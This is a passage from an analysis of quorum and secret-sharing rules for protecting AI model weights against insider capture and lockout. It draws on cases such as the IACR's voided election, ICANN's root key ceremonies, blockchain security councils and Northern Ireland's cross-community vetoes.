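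Neither calculation counts the chance that someone will report the offer of a bribe, which also protects small groups. In both models the cheapest plan is to approach more people than the rule requires, but a usurper who approaches six keyholders to save on bribes runs a much greater risk of exposure than one who approaches three. Mixing constituencies probably adds to this risk, because an outsider has no career at the company to protect by staying silent. This may be the best argument for mixed quorums, since it holds even if an outsider would accept a small bribe. It depends on the outsider knowing whom to tell, and on that person not answering to the chief executive.

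The need for secrecy also makes cheap bribery harder. Louis-Sidois and Musolff assume that the briber announces her offers publicly, so everyone knows how many others have been offered money. A plotter cannot do that without revealing the plot, but she can still tell an outsider that the others have already agreed and that refusing would achieve nothing. Louis-Sidois and Musolff point out that a chief executive can win directors' support with small favours if the directors expect a decision to pass anyway. Keyholders who can speak privately to one another can check the plotter's claim before acting on it.

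Threats may be harder to resist than bribes. *A Capture Theory of Committees* notes that a threat that works never has to be carried out, so the person making it gives up little. It concludes that threats are a reason to have a larger committee or to shield its members, as courts do when they isolate a jury. A chief executive can threaten to dismiss every employee on the roster without spending anything, so requiring approval from more employees adds almost no protection. The same threat has no force against an outsider whose fee and position do not depend on the company.

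### Tracing and punishing the sale of a share

Keyholders may be less willing to sell if someone can trace a sold share to them. In the constituency example with a key of 11, every director holds 5, so a leaked 5 could have come from any of them. The outsiders hold 0, 3 and 6, so a leaked 3 points to outsider 2. A company that wants to trace leaks should give every keyholder a different number, even in a constituency where one approval is enough.

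A careful seller could hide her share in a sealed program instead of handing it over. The program would accept a share from one more outsider and return the outsiders' summand, 14. Cryptographers call a secret-sharing scheme traceable if an investigator who obtains such a program can work out whose share is inside. Shamir's arithmetic already helps the investigator. He pretends to be outsider 2 and enters two invented shares, first 0 and then 1. If the program contains outsider 1's share, it returns 0 and then 16, a change of −1 modulo 17. If it contains outsider 3's share, it returns 5 and then 8, a change of 3. The change depends on the hidden share's position on the line, so it identifies the seller.

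Tracing helps against a keyholder who sells a share before the usurper has a quorum. It helps much less once an authorised set of keyholders is working together, because they can rebuild the key and hand over either the key or the decrypted weights, neither of which shows whose shares they used. Tracing also requires the company to record who received which share, and a dishonest record-keeper could use that record to frame someone.

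The company could punish sellers by making each keyholder pay a deposit that anyone can claim by presenting that keyholder's share. Colluders who showed one another their shares would then risk losing their deposits. Dal Bó's analysis supports the general idea. He shows that voters who can bind themselves to penalise anyone who votes yes can raise the cost of capture as far as their wealth and the enforcement of their agreement allow. But colluders can use a joint computation to combine their shares without revealing them, as Multichain's servers were supposed to do. The device that rebuilds the key for legitimate use would also receive the shares, so whoever controlled it could claim the deposits.

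Deposits make most sense on open networks, where courts cannot reach anonymous participants. An AI company can rely on contracts and criminal law, which can impose penalties far larger than any deposit an academic could afford. But a chief executive who has captured the quorum is unlikely to sue the people who helped, so the contracts should let an outside body enforce them.

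## Absence, lost shares and lockout

A quorum rule strict enough to keep a usurper from accessing the weights can also lock out the company that set it up. Lockout has four causes: a keyholder permanently loses a share, is temporarily unreachable, leaves a seat that nobody fills, or refuses to approve a request. The rule is partly meant to let keyholders block requests they object to, so refusal can be legitimate. The other three can happen even when everybody wants to unlock the weights.

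Constituency rules are more exposed to absence, lost shares and lockout than plain thresholds. The six directors and staff can open the weights while all three outsiders are away under "any 5 of 9", but not under "one from each constituency". The second rule needs someone from every group to be available, and the outsiders will usually be the hardest to reach, for some of the same reasons that they are independent: they have other jobs, may live in other countries and don't come to the company's office.

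### A lost key and a void election

In 2025 the International Association for Cryptologic Research (IACR), a scholarly society for cryptographers, had to void an election because one person lost part of the key needed to count the votes. Members had voted online for about a month to fill seven posts, using Helios, a system that keeps ballots encrypted. The three members of the election committee acted as trustees, each holding part of the key. Counting the votes required all three, so that no two of them could collude to fix the result or read individual votes.

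Two trustees supplied their parts, but the third had irretrievably lost his, so nobody could recover the result. IACR (2025) called the loss "an honest but unfortunate human mistake". The association scheduled a second election with the same candidates from 21 November to 20 December. The trustee who had lost his part resigned as a trustee.

An AI company would have the same rule if it required approval from a director, an employee and an outsider but appointed only one of each. If any one of them were absent or lost their key share, the company could not meet the quorum.

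For the new election, IACR moved to a rule of two out of three. The heise online news report *WTF* describes this as slightly weakening the system. That seems too mild, because any two trustees can now decrypt without the third, which the old rule existed to prevent. Readers made this point in comments on *IACR Nullifies Election Because of Lost Decryption Key* (Schneier, 2025), and one of them suggested three out of five instead.

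| Rule | Lost keys it survives | Trustees who must collude | Smallest groups that can decrypt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 of 3 | 0 | 3 | 1 |
| 2 of 3 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 3 of 5 | 2 | 3 | 10 |

A three-of-five rule tolerates more lost shares than IACR's new rule and still requires three people to collude. However, the association would have had to find two trustees from outside its three-member committee, and a plotter could have tried ten possible groups of three instead of one.

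IACR also promised its trustees a written procedure to follow before and during the election. It would be useful to have each trustee decrypt a test message while voting is under way. This could reveal a missing key weeks earlier, although it could not rescue votes already encrypted under that key.

### The key that signs the internet's root zone

A much more elaborate mixed quorum protects the domain name system, which turns names such as example.org into the numerical addresses that computers use. The root zone is the list at the top of that system. Digital signatures let computers check that nobody has altered the list, and trust in those signatures rests on one key, the root key signing key. ICANN, the non-profit organisation that coordinates internet names, manages this key through its affiliate PTI, which performs the IANA functions. About every three months, people gather for a "key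 ceremony", where they use the root key to sign the keys that the company Verisign uses to sign the list.

Two sites, in California and Virginia, store the root key in hardware security modules, which are tamper-resistant devices that can use a key without revealing it. IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Policy* (2025) requires three of seven Crypto Officers to activate a device. The officers must come from separate organisations with no affiliation to PTI, ICANN or Verisign. Each has a physical key to an on-site safe-deposit box containing a smart card that helps activate the device.

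The officers can't hold a ceremony alone. ICANN's *DNSSEC Practice Statement for the Root Zone KSK Operator* (2025) also requires an administrator to run it, an internal witness and two safe controllers, one from each of two pairs. That makes at least seven people from four roles. Nobody may hold more than one role, so a person who changes jobs can't be counted in both.

ICANN chose these combinations so that, if 5 per cent of the people in trusted roles are dishonest, the chance that a group could collude is below one in a million. At that rate, the chance that at least three of seven officers are dishonest is about 0.4 per cent, so the staff roles have to reduce the risk by a factor of nearly 4,000. The calculation assumes that each person's honesty is independent of everyone else's, which is doubtful for staff who take instructions from the same organisation. If its leadership could direct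 all of them, the officers would be the only safeguard against collusion.

Seven other outsiders, the Recovery Key Share Holders, make recovery possible if the devices fail. Each holds a share of the key that encrypts the backups, and any five can rebuild it. The backups stay in the operator's safes, and reaching them takes an administrator, an internal witness and a safe controller. Neither five conspiring share holders nor staff who stole a backup could therefore read its contents without the other group's help.

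Share holders may go years without using their shares, so IANA requires each holder to prove every year that they still have their share. ICANN's *Launch FAQ*, an archived page from the system's early days, describes the expected proof as a photograph of the smart card next to a secret phrase supplied by ICANN, presumably to prevent holders from sending an old picture. If holders lost more than one share, ICANN would start planning a new split. Two losses would leave five shares, the minimum needed.

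IANA's policy calls for one procedure when two to four shares are lost and another when more than four are. The distinction makes sense because nobody can be sure where a lost share has gone, and if five are lost, someone else could hold a complete set.

The Crypto Officers need a different safeguard because ordinary ceremonies depend on them travelling to the site. According to the archived page, the average officer was expected to make one or two trips a year, and ICANN would call more than three officers to each ceremony in case of problems such as delayed flights.

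### The ceremony of April 2020

In February 2020, a safe that would not open delayed a ceremony in California by four days, although the officers had arrived. Staff were replacing the safe's lock the day before the ceremony when the bolt jammed, and a locksmith needed about 20 hours over two days to drill through it. Kim Davies (2020), then the president of PTI, recalls in *Root KSK Management in 2020* wondering whether the work would finish before the officers had to fly home. If a company gathers its keyholders in one place, an equipment fault can use up the limited time they are available.

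The pandemic then kept officers away from the next ceremony, due in Virginia on 23 April. Davies reported in late March that some participants had withdrawn, for personal reasons or because of government or company restrictions, and that others could not get flights (Davies (2020), in *Contingency plans for the next Root KSK Ceremony*). Having seven officers for three places protects against absences only if they are mostly unrelated. A travel ban affects everyone who has to fly, so another seven officers overseas would not have helped.

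ICANN's *Minutes* (2020) rank four options for the ceremony, from most to least desirable:

| Option | Main difficulty |
|---|---|
| Hold it as planned | Needs officers to travel internationally |
| Use only officers based in the United States | Exactly three were available, so one illness would stop it |
| Use only staff in the Los Angeles area | No officers in the room |
| Stop signing the root zone | High risk of widespread outages |

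If nobody had produced new signatures, computers that check them would have started rejecting the root zone's data in July.

ICANN chose the staff-only ceremony and moved it to California. An internal committee revised the practice statement on 6 April to allow this, and the board approved the plan on 16 April. *Update on KSK Ceremony 41* (Sarras, 2020) includes a forwarded message from 14 April in which Davies described already working with four outside officers to transfer their credentials to "four trusted surrogates" near Los Angeles.

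The four officers wrapped their safe-deposit keys in opaque material, sealed them in tamper-evident bags and sent each key to a different member of staff. According to The Register's *Internet root keymasters must think they're cursed* (2020), the bags were to stay closed until the ceremony so each officer could check over video that the key was as they had sent it. Only seven people, all employees of PTI or ICANN, were in the room. The officers watched remotely and could raise objections on a private video call.

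Those present at the 2020 ceremony signed material for three quarters instead of one, as IANA's *Root KSK Ceremony 41* (2020) records. ICANN kept the later signatures and released them in stages. The last set went to Verisign on 16 November (Pavez (2020)), so ICANN did not need another ceremony that year. The practice did not become permanent, and IANA's *Root KSK Ceremony 62* (2026) lists a single quarter for the August 2026 ceremony.

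### What remained of the outsiders' check

When Davies first described the plan on a mailing list, Myasoedov (2020) warned that using the credentials without the officers present would "shatter confidence" in the model. Davies replied that trust should not depend on the officers alone. An outside firm audited the operation every year, anyone could watch the ceremonies, and ICANN published the recordings, software and logs.

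Each had a point, but about a different protection. In April 2020 the outsiders could still help detect misuse, but they could no longer prevent it. In a normal ceremony, three outsiders have to turn up and open their boxes, and they can stop the proceedings by refusing. This time, staff held everything they needed to operate the key. An officer could object on the call, but if the people in the room had ignored the objection, nothing physical would have stopped them. The same staff could have opened the bags early and used the key in private, though broken seals, door logs and camera footage might have exposed them afterwards.

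Giving the four keys to four people offered some protection against a disloyal employee but very little against an instruction from the organisation's leaders, which is the threat that matters most for model weights.

Even in normal times, the officers can't stop a determined operator, because their cards never leave its building. Another message in *Contingency plans for the next Root KSK Ceremony* explains that each box takes two keys, the officer's and the ceremony administrator's. The operator can drill the box instead of using the officer's key, and had already done so for two officers who resigned. IANA's policy also publishes the cards' PIN and requires the same one on every card, so anyone who gets three cards needs no other secret from the officers. ICANN's board minutes state that the sites were "expressly designed" to allow staff-only ceremonies in a disaster.

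This is a reasonable design for a signing key. Davies explains that it mainly guards against undetected access, because an operator that detects a break-in can replace the key. An AI company has no such remedy, because copied weights remain usable. If it kept its outsiders' shares in its own building, it could detect a break-in but not prevent one. If the outsiders kept their shares elsewhere, nobody could drill a way in, but a company in ICANN's position in April 2020 would have had no way to proceed.

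Signing nine months of material at once had a smaller drawback of the same kind, because the officers gave up two later chances to withhold their cards. This did limited harm because each signature covers particular keys for particular dates. A decrypted copy of the weights has no such limits, so keyholders should not approve decryption months in advance merely to avoid a meeting. An approval service could safely pre-approve something narrower, such as restarting the model on named servers.

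### Seats that nobody fills

A body can also lose its quorum because seats are vacant. The World Trade Organization's Appellate Body has seven seats, and three members hear each appeal. Appointments need the consensus of the member governments, and the United States blocked them from 2017. As terms expired, membership fell to one in December 2019, and the body could no longer hear new appeals. In January 2025, President Trump dismissed a member of the US National Labor Relations Board, leaving two members on a five-seat board that needs three to decide cases.

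Whoever controls appointments or dismissals can cause a lockout by leaving a constituency's seats empty, and can choose when it happens. A chief executive who left the outsiders' seats empty would be locked out too, but could still gain if the company has a fallback that hands control to the leadership, or if the lockout would persuade everyone else to drop the requirement for an outsider. The people who can leave a seat empty should not benefit from the resulting lockout.

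The IQA, quadball's governing body, avoided a deadlock in 2026. Its constitution requires four trustees, but an election produced only one to join the two already serving. The current officers were responsible for reaching the minimum, so they advertised online for volunteers, and IQA's *Board of Trustees 2026* (2026) announced four new members. This worked because the officers could fill seats without a full board, but it also let them choose their new colleagues. For a company's outside keyholders, a university or an audit institution could make emergency appointments instead.

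With secret sharing, a former keyholder's share still works until the others replace their shares and erase the old ones, whereas a board member whose term has ended can no longer vote. A company can therefore avoid a gap by having outside keyholders keep their shares until their successors have received new ones. It should put this in their contracts, because otherwise a former keyholder may doubt whether she is still allowed to help.

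Secret sharing makes recovery harder once too few shares remain. In the earlier example, any two of the three outsiders could issue a share to a newcomer without rebuilding the secret. If one outsider dies, the other two can still do this. If a second dies before a newcomer receives a share, the survivor can't issue one, and no appointment can restore the outsiders' part of the key. A vacancy is therefore urgent even while access still works normally.

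### Spare members, deputies and recovery shares

The simplest remedy is to appoint more people to the group that is hardest to assemble. The table compares ways of enlarging the outsiders' group when the rule requires two outsiders. A deputy holds a copy of one outsider's share, so an outsider and her own deputy count as only one of the two.

| Outsiders' group | People | Absences it always survives | Pairs who can meet the requirement |
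|---|---|---|---|
| Three outsiders | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| Five outsiders | 5 | 3 | 10 |
| Three outsiders, each with a deputy | 6 | 3 | 12 |
| Six outsiders | 6 | 4 | 15 |

If two outsiders must approve access, having five outsiders instead of three means the quorum can still be met with three of them absent instead of one, but it also gives a usurper ten pairs to try instead of three. Keeping three outsiders and giving each a deputy with a copy of their share tolerates no more absences than having five outsiders, and it creates more pairs that a usurper could capture. Separate shares are therefore better than copies if the company can find enough independent people.

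Deputies are still useful when an institution holds the share, because the institution can replace an ill employee without involving anyone else. But the employee and the deputy probably work in the same building, so a closure would affect both. A deputy must also belong to the same constituency, whereas the surrogates in 2020 were employees of the organisation that the officers were supposed to check.

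Where the spare members live matters as much as how many there are. The root key's officers are spread around the world to make collusion harder, but Davies called this "your worst enemy" in a crisis like the pandemic. A company could appoint some outsiders who live near its offices and others in different countries. It could also let keyholders take part remotely, without travelling, though they would then depend on their screens to show what they were approving.

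Recovery shares add a second group of holders for emergencies without changing the everyday roster. A usurper can then go through either group and will choose the easier one. How easy the recovery route is depends on what its holders can rebuild. In the earlier example, the dealer split the key, 11, into 5 for the directors, 9 for the staff and 14 for the outsiders. Suppose the company appoints seven recovery holders and lets any five act. If their shares rebuild the whole key, 11, those five can unlock the weights without a director, an employee or a regular outsider. If their shares rebuild only the outsiders' 14, they can stand in for missing outsiders but still need a director and an employee.

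The narrower version is safer, but it helps only if the outsiders' shares are lost. The company could give the other two parts their own recovery holders, but it would have to find more people. It also has to choose the holders of the 14 recovery shares as carefully as it chooses the outsiders, because a leader who already controls the directors and staff needs to win over only five of them. The company could add a further safeguard based on ICANN's arrangement. The recovery shares could decrypt a sealed backup of the outsiders' part, kept by a separate institution, so the leader would have to win over that institution as well.

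Inventories and drills are the easiest remedy because they need no new keyholders. A photograph can show that someone has a smart card, but not that the card still works. A keyholder can use the checking values published under Feldman's method to test whether her stored share is intact, without anyone rebuilding the key. A full rehearsal with the same people and equipment, but with a dummy key and a worthless file, would reveal a forgotten password or a broken device without exposing the weights.

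Even these exercises give attackers an opening. Keyholders who receive a yearly request for proof may respond to a forged one, and anyone who hears about a drill learns where the keyholders will be. A genuine inventory never requires keyholders to send the share itself, so a request for it should always prompt a phone call.

The company also needs to decide how quickly it must be able to gather a quorum. IANA's policy requires the operator to be able to hold a ceremony with at least 30 days' notice. That suits work scheduled months ahead, but an AI company that had to decrypt its weights after every server failure could not wait that long.

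### What permanent lockout would cost

The cryptologists could repeat their election, with another month's delay and some embarrassment. The root key's operator can also start again. If it loses the key and can't recover a backup, it must generate and publish a new one under IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Disaster Recovery and Business Continuity Procedure* (2025). IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Emergency KSK Rollover Plan* (2025) puts the time to restore essential operations, including generating keys, at 48 hours. The wider repair would take longer, because computers around the world have to start trusting the new key.

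A company that loses its key can't decrypt the file with a new one, and guessing a 256-bit key is not feasible. If no other copy exists, the company has to train the model again. RAND cited training costs of up to nearly $200 million for one model, which gives a sense of the possible expense. The company would also lose months of use and have to repeat its safety tests, because the new model would probably not be identical to the old one.

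If the model is still running when the company discovers the lost shares, its servers hold another copy of the weights in usable form, and staff could save that copy and encrypt it under a new key. But a server that lets staff export the weights in an emergency also lets them do so without a quorum at any other time. A company that fears its own insiders should block such exports, even though this gives up its best chance of recovering the weights. A retired model that no longer runs anywhere can't be recovered this way.

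The cost of a lockout also depends on which file the company has locked. It could recreate a fine-tuned version without guardrails from the base model for a small fraction of the original training cost, so it can use a strict rule with few spare members for that version. Losing the base model would be far more expensive. For its highest security level, RAND advises that there should be no other way to retrieve a lost key, which leaves the shares as the only protection against that loss. A company that follows this advice should have enough spare members in every constituency to survive several losses at once, and should replace the first lost share without waiting for a second.

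## Vetoes, deadlock and fallback routes

Lost shares and cancelled flights can lock a company out by accident, but a constituency rule also lets each required group do so deliberately by refusing approval. For example, when the rule requires one person from each constituency, the three outsiders can keep the file closed if they all refuse.

### Refusing on the merits and refusing for a price

Suppose the company wants to copy the weights to a new data centre, and the outsiders refuse because nobody has tested the building's security. They are vetoing the request on its merits and would approve it once someone had run the tests. Now suppose they have no objection to the data centre but refuse until the company doubles their fees. Economists call this hold-up. The fee the outsiders can demand then depends on how badly the company needs their consent, regardless of how risky the request is.

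Refusals over security are hard to tell apart from refusals used to bargain, because a keyholder who wants a higher fee has every reason to talk about security. It helps to ask whether meeting the keyholder's demand would make the request safer, as a security test would but a higher fee would not. A company could therefore require keyholders to give a written reason for every refusal and a condition that would lift it. Some cases would still be unclear. An outside keyholder who thinks nobody should build such models might sincerely refuse every request because of the risk, so the company and its outside keyholders need to agree beforehand which risks the veto covers.

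A constituency that withholds approval to win concessions can extract at most what the company would lose by waiting for another way to access the weights. If there is no other way, that loss could be the cost of training the model again. If a second route opens after 30 days, it is what the company would lose from a 30-day delay.

### Paying people to do nothing

A higher threshold makes a quorum harder to capture but easier to block, and easy blocking is most dangerous when the quorum must act to stop something.

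L2BEAT's *Stages update* described such a case at Optimism in January 2025. Optimism's software normally let anyone challenge a false record of who owned what. In an emergency, the Optimism Foundation could switch that system off and rely on records that only the foundation could propose or challenge. The security council could still reverse a false record within seven days, but only if 10 of its 13 members agreed. A dishonest foundation could have blocked a reversal by bribing four members not to act, or only one if all 13 had needed to agree. It could then have switched off the challenges, posted a false record, waited a week and taken all the money in the bridge.

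It is also easier to bribe a keyholder to stay silent than to approve. L2BEAT notes in its survey of security councils that anyone can see who voted, but nobody can tell whether a member who didn't vote was opposed or just unavailable. A keyholder bribed to stay silent therefore risks much less than one who hands over a share.

A briber can also use Dal Bó's penny bribes to block a request. If the rule requires approval from two of the three outsiders, the briber can offer each of the three a penny to stay silent. None of them is decisive, because the other two's silence would block the request anyway, so three pennies are enough. The trick fails if the rule requires only one outsider's approval, because all three then have to stay silent and each of them is decisive.

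When a constituency does not respond, locked weights stay locked, which does not help someone trying to steal them. The delay does help a rival who wants to slow the company down, or an insider who already has improper access and needs the quorum not to revoke it. This is one reason to set separate quorums for starting a model and stopping one.

### Who should approve rules for AI chips

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees Part III* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) gives the most detailed analysis of vetoes over AI. It considers the kind of chips that Dalrymple discussed, which enforce rules about what they may compute. In the basic design, a small set of approvers, probably major states or blocs, must all sign each change to those rules.

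Unanimity stops any group of states from rewriting the rules against another, but it also means that a new restriction passes only if the approver least worried about the risk accepts it. Adding approvers slows down every decision and makes it more likely that one of them is unworried.

The main alternative to giving each state a veto is to require a supermajority. Aarne and Petrie warn that the other states could then combine against one state, for example by slowing down a type of chip that it mainly uses, to make it share its technology. They expect major states to insist on enough votes to block changes alone, which would give those states a veto again. But they also see an argument for letting a supermajority overrule a single state, since this could counter a concentration of power. States might agree to this if none knew which would be overruled.

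Expiry dates make the veto much stronger. Aarne and Petrie suggest that each version of the rules lapse after a set time, such as three months, so that every chip follows the current ones. If the approvers cannot agree on the next version, the chips shut down, so any approver can demand concessions in return for its signature. The danger is greatest if one approver has found a way around the controls on its own chips, because it could refuse to sign and disable everyone else's.

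They therefore propose that a majority of approvers could extend the existing rules, but changing the rules would still require all of them. However, after everyone has signed a stricter version, a few approvers could secretly extend the old one and keep using it in some of their data centres. Requiring more signatures for an extension makes this harder, but it again lets approvers withhold their signatures to make demands. With three approvers and a majority requirement, two could do this to the third. Chips could also report which version they run, although an owner could claim that some had been lost in transit. A signing device that numbers each signature could also prevent an approver from secretly signing two conflicting versions.

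A restrictive baseline would lower the stakes of deadlock, because chips whose rules had expired would still run small computations, and perhaps most work other than AI research. Aarne and Petrie compare this baseline to a bill of rights, because no later rule could remove it. They think it would be very hard to build into early versions, and that major states would not accept indefinite exclusion from frontier research.

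Finally, they consider embracing the veto. If AI development could endanger everyone, it may be right to continue only with the consent of all the major stakeholders. They think this is most feasible if the veto covers chips used for research, while chips that run existing services fall back to the baseline.

A company could copy the distinction between renewing a permission and changing it. Permission to run a model on named servers might lapse every three months unless any five of the nine keyholders renewed it unchanged. Adding servers or exporting a copy would require approval from every constituency. The outsiders could not then shut down the business by doing nothing, but the directors and staff could keep renewing a permission that the outsiders had come to regret.

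Expiry works only where a device keeps checking for permission. A chip can stop when its rules lapse, but a decrypted copy of the weights stays readable. Keyholders also have less bargaining power than states, which can threaten trade or build their own chips. A veto is easier to justify at a company because a refusal halts one firm's plans rather than an entire industry, but it is also harder to justify because three outsiders on a company's roster can hardly claim to represent everyone the model might affect.

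### Northern Ireland's cross-community rules

Northern Ireland's Assembly has required group consent for key decisions since the 1998 agreement that largely ended 30 years of conflict. Members register as unionist (in favour of staying in the United Kingdom), nationalist (in favour of a united Ireland) or other. A key decision needs either a majority of all votes cast and a majority within each of the two main groups, or 60 per cent of all votes cast and at least 40 per cent of the votes in each group. The second option has the same form as a constituency rule with a minimum total. Members registered as "other" count only towards the total.

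Northern Ireland's government is more fragile than one would expect from its voting rules. The First Minister and deputy First Minister have equal powers, and if one resigns, the other loses office too. Under a 2006 deal, the largest party in the largest group nominates the First Minister and the largest party in the second-largest group nominates the deputy, so a veto meant for a whole community passed to a single party.

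Both main parties have used it. Martin McGuinness of the nationalist party Sinn Féin resigned in January 2017 after a scandal over heating subsidies, and the institutions did not return for three years. In February 2022, the First Minister from the Democratic Unionist Party (DUP) resigned over Northern Ireland's trade arrangements after Brexit. After the election that May, the DUP would not nominate a deputy First Minister or help elect a Speaker, and the Assembly could do no business without a Speaker. One candidate for Speaker had the support of 71 per cent of members, including some unionists, but could not take office. According to the Northern Ireland Affairs Committee's *The effectiveness of the institutions of the Belfast/Good Friday Agreement* (2023), the institutions had been dormant for about 40 per cent of their existence by December 2023.

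The 2022 boycott resembles hold-up, because the DUP had no particular objection to the candidate for Speaker. It wanted the British government to change an agreement with the European Union that the Assembly had no power to change. The party's supporters could reply that the agreement threatened their place in the United Kingdom, which was the interest the veto was supposed to protect.

The committee of British MPs also defends the safeguards, which have stopped either community from governing without the other's consent. In 1998, few people thought a government without both could survive. The Assembly has been productive when it has worked, passing 67 laws between 2011 and 2016, compared with 79 in Scotland and 28 in Wales, which have no such safeguards. But public services have suffered. Witnesses described the longest health waiting times in the United Kingdom and a habit of shelving any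 change that one side might block. The main argument for the vetoes is that peace would not have lasted without them, and these comparisons cannot test that.

Voters also made the boycott easier to sustain. Two legal scholars told the committee that the boycott had secured the DUP's core vote. Keyholders do not stand for election, but an outside keyholder from a campaigning organisation may have supporters who would reward a refusal, which makes a long deadlock more likely.

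A veto over one measure does less damage than a veto over the whole government. Thirty members of the Northern Ireland Assembly can make a vote subject to the cross-community rules by signing a "petition of concern". Since 2022 the signatories have had to come from more than one party and confirm the petition after 14 days. In November 2026 a bill on Irish-medium education fell after a DUP petition, as Tuairisc.ie's *Bille Gaelscolaíochta Shinn Féin caite i dtraipisí i ndiaidh vóta i Stormont* reports, but the government stayed in place.

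The rules still disadvantage anyone outside the two named groups. Slugger O'Toole's *Has Northern Ireland’s community veto problem been solved?* (2026) reports calculations by the legal scholar Alex Schwartz, who used the Banzhaf index to compare the cross-community rules with simple majority voting. The Alliance Party registers as "other" and is now the third-largest party. The cross-community rules reduce the share of possible line-ups in which it is decisive by about 41 percentage points, and only the DUP gains from them.

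The committee recommended electing the Speaker and the two First Ministers by a two-thirds majority. Blocking a two-thirds vote takes 31 of the 90 seats, and the DUP had 25, so the party would have lost its power to block these elections alone. A community with more than a third of the seats could still block them if its members voted together. This is the roster method described earlier, in which a high plain threshold protects a large group without naming it. It would not protect a community whose share fell below a third.

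Other proposals would pass a refused nomination to another party. The nationalist SDLP called for this in November 2026, according to 4ni's *SDLP Unveils Three-Phase Plan To End Stormont Stalemate* (2026). Even Sinn Féin, which holds one of the two vetoes, has proposed letting smaller parties replace larger ones that opt out, as Emerson describes in *Sinn Féin’s plans for Stormont reform are historic. Naturally they’re being ignored* (2026). Witnesses to the committee warned that a party could accept the post and then resign repeatedly, and that a government without a leading unionist or nationalist might not be accepted as legitimate.

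### Every fallback is another way in

Passing a refused nomination to another party is a fallback, a second route used when the normal one fails. For model weights, a fallback adds authorised sets to the access rule. Someone trying to seize the weights can then use whichever route is easier, and anyone who wants to block access has to block every route.

The table shows the effect on the roster of nine when the normal rule requires one person from each constituency. It uses the earlier figures of 1 unit to win over a director, 2 for an employee and 10 for an outsider.

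| Fallback | Cheapest way to open the weights | Cost | Can the three outsiders block for good? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 director, 1 employee, 1 outsider | 13 | Yes |
| After 30 days, any 5 of 9 | 3 directors, 2 staff | 7 | No |
| After 30 days, 1 director and 1 employee | 1 director, 1 employee | 3 | No |
| An arbitrator who costs 4 can replace the outsider | 1 director, 1 employee, the arbitrator | 7 | Only if the arbitrator agrees |
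| An arbitrator who costs 50 can replace the outsider | 1 director, 1 employee, 1 outsider | 13 | Only if the arbitrator agrees |
| Any 5 of 9 can restart the model but not open the file | 1 director, 1 employee, 1 outsider | 13 | Yes, but the model can run |

A fallback to "any 5 of 9" almost halves the effort needed to capture the quorum, even if the company expects to use it rarely. A chief executive who already controls the directors and staff would not need to win over any outsiders. She could wait for a deadlock, or cause one by making requests the outsiders are bound to refuse. ICANN's emergency procedure for the root key similarly gave the operator's own staff everything they needed to use the key.

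The 30-day wait offers some protection that the table leaves out, because the outsiders can use it to alert a regulator, go to court or make the dispute public. Taiko's council also requires its smaller quorum to wait before acting. A smaller quorum is easier to defend if it acts more slowly and gives others more chance to object. The waiting period should start only when every keyholder has received notice, and someone outside the company should be able to stop it. Secret sharing cannot enforce a delay, so the company would need an approval service, or an outside institution that withholds a necessary share until the period ends.

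A quorum rule can also let a constituency delay a decision instead of vetoing it. According to Slugger O'Toole, Belgium's mechanism for protecting its language groups delays a measure without blocking it. A group can then extract only the concessions that others would make to avoid the delay, but a leader willing to wait can always get the measure through.

An arbitrator can instead ask whether a refusal is justified. In Bosnia, a community's claim that a measure threatens its "vital interest" goes to conciliation. If that fails, the Constitutional Court requires proof that the measure would harm that interest. Schwartz proposes a similar test for Northern Ireland, in which a court would presume that petitions on subjects such as language and flags are justified unless the other side showed that the measure would do no appreciable harm. For model weights, the agreement might presume that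 a refusal on security grounds is valid unless the company proves otherwise. This would separate objections on the merits from demands for money better than the keyholders could by arguing among themselves.

An arbitrator who holds a share of the key can open the weights with a director and an employee, and so becomes a target for bribery. If the arbitrator can only order an outsider to approve, controlling the arbitrator isn't enough to open the weights, but the fallback is weaker because the outsider may defy the order. Either kind of arbitrator needs a deadline, because a court case can outlast the emergency.

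The British government can step in as a last resort when Northern Ireland's parties are deadlocked. When they could not agree a budget in November 2026, the minister responsible warned that he might have to set one himself, according to Slugger O'Toole's *Weekly Bulletin 21/11/26* (2026). Stepping in keeps public money flowing, but it may also give the parties less reason to compromise. An AI company's leaders would have even less reason to do so if whoever stepped in were likely to take their side.

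A veto can also expire. The security council of ENS, a naming system built on Ethereum, had a veto due to lapse on 24 July 2026. *Renewal of the Security Council (Term 2)*, a proposal by avsa.eth, would have extended the veto for two years, but voters rejected it. An expiry date prevents an outdated council from blocking decisions forever. For an AI company, an expiry date would be risky, because the leadership could remove the outsiders' veto just by failing to renew it.

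### If the keyholders disappear

The last fallback in the table is safer because it leads back to normal operation rather than to the weights. Scroll, another rollup, used this kind of fallback. A small group could pause the network indefinitely in an emergency, and ordinary decisions needed approval from 9 of the 12 members of Scroll's security council. If lifting a pause had also needed nine, any four members could have kept users' money frozen by doing nothing. Scroll instead let any three members lift a pause, so keeping the money frozen would have required ten members to refuse.

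A fallback that lets three members lift a pause is dangerous because mistaken or corrupt members could lift a pause that was stopping a real attack. At an AI company, this kind of fallback suits a model that stopped because of a technical failure, but restarting a model that someone stopped for behaving dangerously is risky.

A pause that expires automatically needs no quorum. Optimism's foundation can now pause the system quickly, but L2BEAT reports that the pause expires after six months and that the foundation cannot repeat it without the council's approval.

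L2BEAT's *Stage 1 requirements update* proposed a stricter standard, the "walkaway test". Under the existing rule, nobody should be able to freeze users' money indefinitely or approve a false withdrawal without compromising at least 75 per cent of the council, software bugs aside. The test would require this to hold even if the council were permanently inactive. L2BEAT had noticed some projects giving emergency duties to a minority of the council when they could have built systems users could operate themselves.

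On Starknet, a single company-controlled operator normally processed transactions, and any three of the twelve council members could take over if the operator failed or refused to serve someone. In principle, ten members would have to refuse before users were stuck. But L2BEAT doubted that the council could run the demanding computations in time, and nobody had specified how a blocked user should contact the council. An AI company could make the same mistake by giving outsiders the right to restart a model without the engineers or servers to do it.

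Starknet's reply, *Feedback and Counterproposal on L2Beat's Stage 1 Requirements Proposed Update*, accepted the goal but wanted to move it to a later stage of independence. It argued that the test replaced the assumption that an honest council majority could repair a failure with the far more demanding assumption that the system could survive without any governance. It also argued that the greater danger in the medium term was a single operator deciding whose transactions to include. L2BEAT's preferred remedy, which lets users force a transaction through, is too slow for financial trades that take seconds. Starknet therefore proposed that the later stage require both forced transactions, with a fallback in case the operators stop, and several operators sharing the work. The objection about timing is fair, and the fallback would still be needed if all the operators stopped at once.

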